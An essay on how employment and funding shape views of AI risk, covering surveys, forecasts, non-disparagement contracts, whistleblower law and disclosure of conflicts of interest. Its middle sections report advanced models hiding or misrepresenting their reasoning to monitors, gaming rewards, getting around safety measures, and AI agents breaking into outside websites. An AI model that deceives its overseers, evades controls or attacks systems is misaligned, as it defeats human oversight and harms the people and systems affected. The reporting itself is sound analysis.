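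The AI experts Pew surveyed were much more optimistic than the public, whereas safety researchers are more worried than other AI experts. These findings are compatible because Pew asked mostly about ordinary benefits and harms.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Company experts may have been loyal to their industry, or they may have seen safeguards that academics hadn't. People who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities.

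Members of the public who are more familiar with AI can also be less worried about it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 54 per cent of people who used AI at work every day worried about AI taking jobs, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't use it. People who used it daily both at work and at home worried less about every harm the survey listed, but they were also about twice as likely as the general public to describe themselves as early adopters of technology. Anthropic thought this difference probably explained why they worried less, in which case their lower worry would be a selection effect.

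### Staff who doubt their own models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the best recent evidence against the claim that working at an AI company makes people complacent. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies.

They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or showed a misleading version of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

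An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Many people who work with these models every day seem worried about them, which would be surprising if employment simply made people complacent. Their worry could cost them money, since their employers earn revenue by releasing models. What they learned, or a concern they already had when they joined, must have outweighed their financial interest. That interest may still have made them less worried than they would be if they worked for a university.

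Mills's report can't show how common these doubts are. Two dozen people would be about half a per cent of Anthropic's staff, and some of the sources worked outside both companies. An employee who thinks the models are fine has little reason to contact a journalist, so the sources probably overrepresent worried people. Anthropic could have measured the doubts by asking the 1,334 employees in its August poll whether the company could safely release its strongest model.

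Some evidence also suggests that staff changed their minds in response to events. A source told Axios that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about safety. If existing employees became more worried within weeks of an incident, selection can't explain the change. But this is one anonymous source, and employees may have both learned from the incident and influenced one another.

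Opinions also differ about who inside the companies is complacent. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But a researcher named Marks, whom Fortune quoted after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, equity can't be the main influence on staff opinion, because senior employees usually have the most. Senior employees may be more concerned because they have seen more worrying test results, or because they joined early, when Anthropic hired mainly from the AI safety community.

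### Forecasts that have come due

If insiders expect rapid progress because they know more, rather than because they have persuaded one another, their predictions should be more accurate than outsiders'.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best comparison between experts and superforecasters. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed questions settled by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

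| Result achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters had expected a gold-medal performance in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved it in July 2025. Outside forecasters had made a similar mistake before. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI progress. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13 per cent by June 2022, but a Google model scored 50 per cent.

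The experts gave each of the four results in the table between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four depended heavily on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is closer to a single test, which would favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios together would give about 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent. On the settled questions as a whole, which also covered subjects such as climate and disease, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

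The tournament's experts also weren't chosen for having access to unreleased models, so their better forecasts show the value of knowing the field more than the value of being an insider. Company insiders tend to make predictions in interviews and essays, where nobody scores them systematically. Their best-known predictions include some bad misses:

- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists.
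- In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla, the carmaker he runs, would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020. It had none.
- In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was true at Anthropic, but it wasn't true of the software industry as a whole.

Amodei's prediction was much more accurate for his own company than for others. Insiders may understand what a model can do but misjudge how soon other people will use it, because their own workplace adopts new tools unusually fast. Musk's failed prediction is harder to classify, since a chief executive promoting a product may not believe the date he gives.

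Insiders have had successes too. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect AI that matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. By November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof, produced with an unreleased version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, as Mills reported. The result suggests that the 91 per cent of staff were closer to the truth than the public, although it covers only one discipline, and mathematics has no Nobel Prize. The public's expectations had also begun to rise: the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 per cent in August to 44 per cent when Morning Consult repeated its survey in September, according to Park.

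Some people have predicted AI progress well without inside knowledge. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story in which chatbots became popular and companies spent vast sums on larger models. He expected AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in 2022. He also wrongly expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories. Still, his successes show that a careful outsider could learn a lot from published research.

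These examples are a poor substitute for a full record, because admirers and critics each remember the forecasts that support their view. Companies could provide better evidence by asking staff for forecasts with clear deadlines and letting outsiders score them. The forecasts would have to cover events that staff can't bring about themselves, since an employee who predicts next month's product launch may only know the planned date.

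### Why good forecasts of AI progress aren't enough

Someone can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Suppose an insider thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of extremely capable AI by 2035 and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. An outsider puts those figures at 30 and 50 per cent. If neither expects a catastrophe without such AI, the insider's overall risk estimate is 4.5 per cent and the outsider's is 15. If the AI arrives by 2035, the insider made the better forecast of progress, but we still don't know whether the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent or 50.

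The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project largely agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100, but disagreed about how dangerous it would be. A perfect record of forecasting capabilities would therefore not have settled their disagreement. This is consistent with the 2022 tournament, in which forecasters' short-term accuracy was not linked to their risk estimates.

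Insiders' knowledge is more relevant when it concerns control. In 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that AI systems might find ways to earn rewards without doing what their designers wanted. Mills describes advanced models doing this, including by getting around safety measures. Safety researchers deserve some credit for predicting it. Staff who see failed containment tests also have good reason to raise their estimate of the chance that a stronger model will escape control.

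But a loss of control is only one step towards extinction. Suppose someone puts the chance of extremely capable AI at 80 per cent, the chance that it escapes control at 40 per cent, the chance that it then acts against humanity at 30 per cent, and the chance that it succeeds at 25 per cent. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the overall risk is 2.4 per cent. If internal tests showed that escape was twice as likely, the overall risk would double to 4.8 per cent. Even certainty about the first two steps would raise it only to 7.5 per cent, unless the tests also showed something about how the model would behave after escaping or how much damage it could do.

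How much sceptics should revise their risk estimates after poor forecasts of AI progress depends on why they thought the risk was low. Suppose a superforecaster put extinction risk at 0.4 per cent mainly because AI seemed decades away from winning a mathematics gold medal. That forecast was badly wrong, so the superforecaster should raise the estimate. Another superforecaster who made the same mistake about the medal, but chose 0.4 per cent because killing everyone on Earth would be extremely hard, can leave the estimate almost unchanged.

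## How does affiliation limit what people say in public?

Outsiders benefit from what staff at AI companies know only if the staff tell them. An employee who believes the risk is 20 per cent can tell a journalist it is 5 per cent, turn down the interview, or give the true figure and leave out the test result behind it. All three are reporting effects, because the employee's belief has not changed. Someone whose belief has really fallen to 5 per cent will give that figure at home too, instead of giving different figures to different listeners.

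Withholding a belief can change what both colleagues and the speaker believe. New colleagues who hear only the reassuring figure may adopt it, and people who keep repeating it may come to believe it, as the competitive debaters persuaded themselves within minutes of learning which side they had to defend.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the contract existed would break it. According to the passage of Piper's report quoted in Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

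*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, quotes the main clauses of the company's non-disparagement agreements. One barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, and another made the signer liable for all damages the company might suffer. The post dates such agreements back to at least 2017 and estimates that more than 500 people may have signed them. The threat to equity came later, because OpenAI had no equity to give while it was purely a nonprofit.

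Under these terms, a former employee could still put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent, but it was dangerous to add that OpenAI's own conduct was one of the reasons.

These contracts also made silence hard to interpret. Suppose 500 people have left a company and five criticise it in public. If half of those with serious concerns speak up, ten people have such concerns, but if a contract keeps 19 out of 20 of them quiet, a hundred people do.

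OpenAI backed down within days and told former employees that it had never cancelled any vested equity and never would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

Sam Altman apologised and wrote that he hadn't known about the equity provision (*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Leaked documents then showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms (Gizmodo, *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*). He may have signed without reading closely, so the signatures don't prove that he knew. In a 2025 court filing, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov, who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, accused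 Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

The LessWrong post invited former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more informative. The logic is the same as with Milgrom's furnace sellers, and it failed for a similar reason, since many people who could have spoken didn't. Only five had publicly confirmed their release when the post appeared. One commenter explained that the release lifted the ban on criticism but not the secrecy clause, so announcing the release seemed to be forbidden. Piper replied that OpenAI had almost certainly released most people. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, who Piper thought probably included the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI.

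Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit contract.

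The letter's text appears in Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, which another signatory gave to a US Senate committee. It argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from filling the gap, and ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

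- not to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by blocking access to vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise such concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

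All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the former employees. That is direct evidence that people will say things anonymously that they won't say under their own names, although the six may have feared different consequences.

Saunders also told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Information like this normally stays inside a company. Someone who knew it would have had good reason to raise their risk estimate, but outsiders couldn't have found it out for themselves.

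### Pressure without a contract

The exit agreements may have mattered less than the attention they received suggests. A former OpenAI employee who had signed one and later worked at METR wrote in the LessWrong discussion that financial penalties had never affected any of their decisions. The former employee had assumed that the contract didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, but still felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. They named three stronger pressures.

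Three pressures limited public criticism of AI companies. The first was ordinary confidentiality, which rules out any criticism based on what someone saw at work. The second was the companies' informal power, since they can lose interest in joint research with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on the staff. The third was a wish to look like a neutral expert and not a campaigner. METR depends on companies for access to their models, so its staff could feel all three pressures even if they own no shares in those companies.

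An employer can also review statements before they go out. If a communications team cuts the most alarming sentence from every draft, writers will soon stop including such sentences, even if no rule forbids them. Loyalty can have the same effect without any review, since few people want to embarrass colleagues they like and think are doing their best.

Safety researchers had more reason to fear for their jobs after OpenAI fired three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. Korbak had been a contact for METR while it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. He said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires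 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) reports that Balesni was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and clearly sides with the three people involved. OpenAI has published no details that would let outsiders judge.

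The firings can silence other staff whichever account is right, because employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say will say less than they could. The three researchers wrote that they feared this was already happening. OpenAI had also dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

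### Whistleblower protection in late 2026

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for staff at frontier AI companies. It bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers and bans retaliation against those who do. The statute, as published by FindLaw, protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate.

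California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of its requirements. For dangers that break no rule, it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who belongs to this group. An engineer on a product team who comes across an alarming result may therefore have no protection. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

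The danger must also be very large. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected a model to help someone kill 30 people would not meet it.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the whistleblower every month and its directors at least every quarter.

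Congress had not passed an equivalent law by August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's is an exception. The European Union's whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

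California's law does not protect disclosures to journalists, private evaluators such as METR, or the public. The law makes it safer to tell the attorney general about a failed safety test, but it does little for someone who wants to explain a high risk estimate in a newspaper.

### Anonymous and attributed estimates

If people hide alarming beliefs, their anonymous estimates should be higher than their public ones. Rob Bensinger expected this before his 2021 survey, partly because he had talked to people at several organisations and found them more worried than published estimates suggested.

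He thought people had several reasons to stay quiet. Those who call a disaster probable, rather than unlikely but worth preparing for, sound like cranks instead of sober scientists and have to answer more objections. Some people also fear causing a panic or being accused of it. Optimists about AI may also be more optimistic about public debate, so they join in more readily.

The results of Bensinger's survey seemed to support him. One reader who kept a list of about 15 earlier estimates found that only about three were higher than the survey's. But the same reader pointed out that three earlier surveys had also been anonymous, and all three had produced lower figures. If anonymity were enough to reveal concern that people had been hiding, those surveys should have revealed it too.

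MIRI staff made up a larger share of respondents in Bensinger's survey than in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's, where only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. This explains only part of the difference between the two surveys' results. Without MIRI staff, the median estimate among those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey was still 26 per cent, well above the other survey's.

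A weaker version of Bensinger's view could still be right. In two conversations with people likely to find high figures off-putting, one researcher who commented on his results had unintentionally given lower odds than usual that powerful AI would arrive soon, and noticed only afterwards. The researcher also felt uneasy about answering 65 per cent in a survey they believed was anonymous, because it might make the whole community look weird. Anonymity protects a person's reputation but not their group's, so anonymous answers may be too low as well.

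The wish not to seem extreme can also lead people to give estimates higher than they believe. A researcher at a campaign group who has come to believe that the risk is 1 per cent may find that harder to admit to colleagues than an estimate of 40 per cent. An anonymous survey of nonprofit staff would then produce lower figures than their public statements. To measure either effect, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that their names would appear beside their answers. The two halves would hold the same beliefs on average, so any difference in their answers would come from what people were willing to say, unless those in the named half were more likely to drop out.

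### What companies and universities publish

An organisation can also shape public beliefs by choosing what to study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability papers. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to harm from products already in use, which appeared in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers.

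The next table gives their counts for five topics, and each count as a share of all that group's generative AI papers. They divided papers with authors from several institutions among those institutions.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
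| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect harms that could lose them sales or get them sued. The figures for misinformation and medicine fit that explanation, but those for hallucinations don't. Hallucinations often embarrass companies, yet the share of papers about them is twice as large at companies as at universities. Companies may study the problems they can fix. Counts of published papers also don't distinguish suppressed results from research that nobody did.

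The study found that companies do not avoid the subject of extinction, although commercial caution would lead us to expect them to. They devoted 16 per cent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent at universities, with a strong emphasis on the behaviour of the model itself. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to the influence of people worried about existential risk. They work for a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, and they regard the emphasis on extinction as a distraction. On their account, company research could make ordinary harms look too small and extreme ones too large.

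Journalists have found more direct signs of suppression. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and delayed some papers on generative AI by six months. Former staff said the company was especially reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. One researcher said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind replied that the changes spared researchers from working on papers that would never win approval, and that the company still published hundreds a year.

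In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economics team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems.

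Companies can also withhold information about incidents. Koch writes that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about at least one case of its agents attacking an outside website, until external investigators found it. Altman replied, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." A delay like this affects outsiders' risk estimates even if every employee who speaks in public is honest, because outsiders lack evidence that the employees have.

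### Employees who criticise in public

Some employees say alarming things under their own names and keep their jobs. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in a public reply agreeing with Jacob Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. As Stanciuc reported, he added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it.

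Hubinger's estimate is strong evidence that company staff can sometimes reveal a high risk estimate. His figure is double the 5 per cent median among AI researchers, and it covers only ten years. He gave it two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the company had good reason to want reassuring statements.

Hubinger's estimate is weaker evidence about what junior staff can say. He leads a team and would be hard to replace, and his estimate didn't contradict the company's public position, since Anthropic's founders had warned about extinction for years. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, a more favorable view than Coxon's claim that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He may simply have believed this, but an employee who also privately agreed with Coxon about the companies' conduct would have risked more by saying so.

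## How are conflicts of interest disclosed in AI safety debates?

Employees can usually say who pays them, even when they can't tell outsiders everything they know. Many people in AI safety disclose this voluntarily, and a few have disclosed more than any journal would require. But there is no common standard, so readers may learn that a funder shares a house with an adviser in one case, and only a job title in another.

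### What a full disclosure contains

A full disclosure gives the tie, its size, its dates and the decisions it could have affected. Suppose someone who publishes a safety rating of an AI company worked there from 2022 to 2024, still owns $400,000 of its shares, and chose the tests but didn't set the final score. Readers who know this can look hardest at the choice of tests, which they couldn't do from a true but vague statement that "the author has worked in industry".

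The best-known disclosure standard comes from medicine, where many leading journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list all support for the work itself, however old, and other relevant ties from the past three years, such as grants, consulting fees, paid travel, patents, unpaid board seats and shares. The form covers ties to nonprofits as well as companies. Journals publish the answers, but authors don't have to give amounts.

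American rules for publicly funded health research take the size of a financial interest into account. Stanford's *PHS and NSF Requirements Regarding Financial Disclosures and Agency Notifications* sets a $5,000 threshold for payments, but researchers must report any equity in a company that isn't publicly traded. Shares belonging to a spouse or dependent child count too. Under this rule, a researcher would have had to report even a single share in Anthropic until the company went public in November 2026. Since then, it would take 61 shares at the offer price of $83 to pass $5,000.

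Much of the debate about AI risk happens in blog posts, podcasts, forum comments and reports self-published by organisations. No editor requires these authors to declare conflicts of interest, so disclosure depends on their habits and their employers' policies. Even public information may not reach the audience. One newcomer to the field was surprised to learn that its major funders had invested in AI companies, and that the podcasts they listened to didn't mention these investments more often.

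### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Under the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) discloses personal relationships in its last two sentences. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

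Open Philanthropy published more about its leader's home life than most funders would. It also stated that it owned no equity in OpenAI and that the grant was not an investment.

Open Philanthropy could have explained in one more sentence which decisions these relationships had affected, but it didn't. It had judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its aims, relying largely on its technical advisers, two of whom, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Readers couldn't tell whether those two had advised on this point, who had approved the grant, or whether Karnofsky had taken part.

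The relationships may also have made the decision better informed. Open Philanthropy expected informal ties between the two staffs to help them work together, and it hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety. These were reasonable grounds for the grant, but someone with friends at OpenAI would find such benefits especially easy to see.

Five months later Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the organisation had changed its mind about what was important to share, and some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant. The organisation had begun to retreat from near-complete openness the year before, as Karnofsky (2016) explained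 in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*.

### Private lists and public statements

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still collects this information from its staff. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and people who provide financial support. The legal team then recommends a response, such as telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case.

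Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, an earlier version of Coefficient's policy, has much the same rules but no section on board seats. Coefficient now generally discourages staff from joining the boards of organisations it funds, because a board member owes loyalty to that organisation. Karnofsky held a board seat of this kind at OpenAI.

The private lists cover more kinds of relationship than most public disclosures do, and a funder can act on them before it makes a decision. But outsiders have to trust that the system works. Suppose investigators had close friends at 20 of the 100 organisations Coefficient funded in a year, and independent reviewers took over all 20 cases. The public would see the same 100 grant announcements as if the investigators had kept those cases.

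The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker popular with effective altruists, considered the opposite approach. *Request for Feedback*, a draft of its policy, proposed that relatively few conflicts should block a grant or make a fund member withdraw completely, and that the fund should compensate by being very open about its conflicts. Members would have to disclose a romantic or sexual relationship with an applicant, even if it had ended within the past year. Readers would learn more than they do from Coefficient, but to get a grant, an applicant might have to let strangers know about a break-up.

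### Working on safety standards while married to Anthropic's president

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its president. In 2023 he took leave from Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety. He planned to start with safety standards for companies, including Anthropic. Companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and governments might later enforce them.

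He had already disclosed that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter asked how he would handle the conflict, noting that OpenAI had made her a vice-president after he joined its board, and that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing relationship disclosures under his leadership. The commenter worried less about dishonesty than about self-deception. Companies may favour voluntary standards that look just good enough to keep governments from intervening, and someone with a stake in a company could come to favour them too without noticing why.

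Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity to charity, though not in a legally binding way, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He regularly mentioned the conflict at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He might limit himself to giving advice without formal powers, or decide that he couldn't work on standards at all. He argued that company employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, would have a lot to say about standards and that it would be wrong to exclude them.

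These answers describe the tie well but don't give its size. The 20 per cent of the shares outside the pledge would be worth $2 million if the whole holding were worth $10 million, and $200 million if it were worth $1 billion. The pledge might not remove the stake in the other 80 per cent either, since someone who plans to give money away usually wants to have more to give.

In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to work on AI policy, and a commenter guessed that he might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most from a pause in AI development. The commenter asked whether he was trying to sell his wife's shares in Anthropic. Karnofsky answered that she had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of them. He said that the decision was hers and that the shares carried voting rights that could affect how Anthropic was run. He also doubted that selling would help much, because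 he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran, even if she owned no shares in it.

He is right that selling the shares would leave the marriage in place, but it would remove one of two reasons for bias. He also said that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it affected them at all. Readers can partly check the claim about the shares by looking at his proposals, but this is harder when a proposal would burden Anthropic but burden its competitors more.

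Karnofsky asked people to judge his arguments on their merits and decide for themselves how much weight to give the conflict of interest created by his marriage. Readers can do that with a published argument, but people who rely on his judgement in a private meeting have less to go on, even if he discloses the conflict at the start.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and promoted its score of 25.2 per cent on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The public learned only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

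Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the rest in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising as a private test set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

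Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was funding the work, but Epoch admitted that it hadn't done this systematically.

The Decoder, citing a LessWrong post, reported that the more than 60 mathematicians were still uninformed after o3's announcement. This probably overstates how little they knew, since Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that some of them had known a company was involved, though not which one. He called the failure to tell the others a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Fortune covered the dispute within days in Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics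 seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Some critics objected much more to OpenAI's access to the problems and answers than to its funding. A company with the answers could train its model on them, and the score would then measure memory as well as ability. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised not to do this, but only verbally. One mathematician who had contributed problems thought even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since outsiders might be unable to check it. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI could keep the promise and still benefit by running many experimental models on the problems and developing the ones that scored best. Some people who had written problems to help the world detect dangerous abilities might not have wanted to help a company develop those abilities.

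Holding back the solutions to 50 problems lets Epoch detect a badly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one. A model that can solve 25 per cent of such problems would get between 7 and 18 of the 50 right about 95 per cent of the time. If a model with a published score of 25 per cent got only 3 right, something would be wrong with that score, but 9 right could be due to either chance or slight inflation.

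Epoch has since disclosed much more. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donors who gave $70,000 or more and the organisations it has worked with, and Epoch has committed to disclosing every research sponsorship and data access agreement with industry. It has disclosed that it worked with OpenAI again in 2026, on an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking answers to open problems. It has also worked with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

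The list of Epoch's funding gives amounts for most donations but none for company contracts, so readers can't work out how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. Coefficient has granted Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That money deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's, because an organisation that relies on a funder concerned about AI risk could come to favour alarming topics, just as one that relies on an AI company could come to favour tests that make the company look good.

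Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a financial interest in that progress. Epoch discloses that it holds the shares but not what they are worth.

### Evaluators who refuse company money and evaluators who charge

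METR mostly avoids company money instead of disclosing it. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. That is stricter than the rule it described to Transformer in March 2026, which covered only some of those employees. The companies give METR a large amount of free access to their models, and METR discloses this on its website without stating its value.

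METR has also promised to disclose, in its assessments of companies, any conflict that it can't remove. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a good example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR examine their best internal models, to find out whether AI agents could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with these companies and explained how this had affected its work:

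- It let any company drop out without the public finding out.
- It set a fairly high bar for challenging the companies' redactions.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

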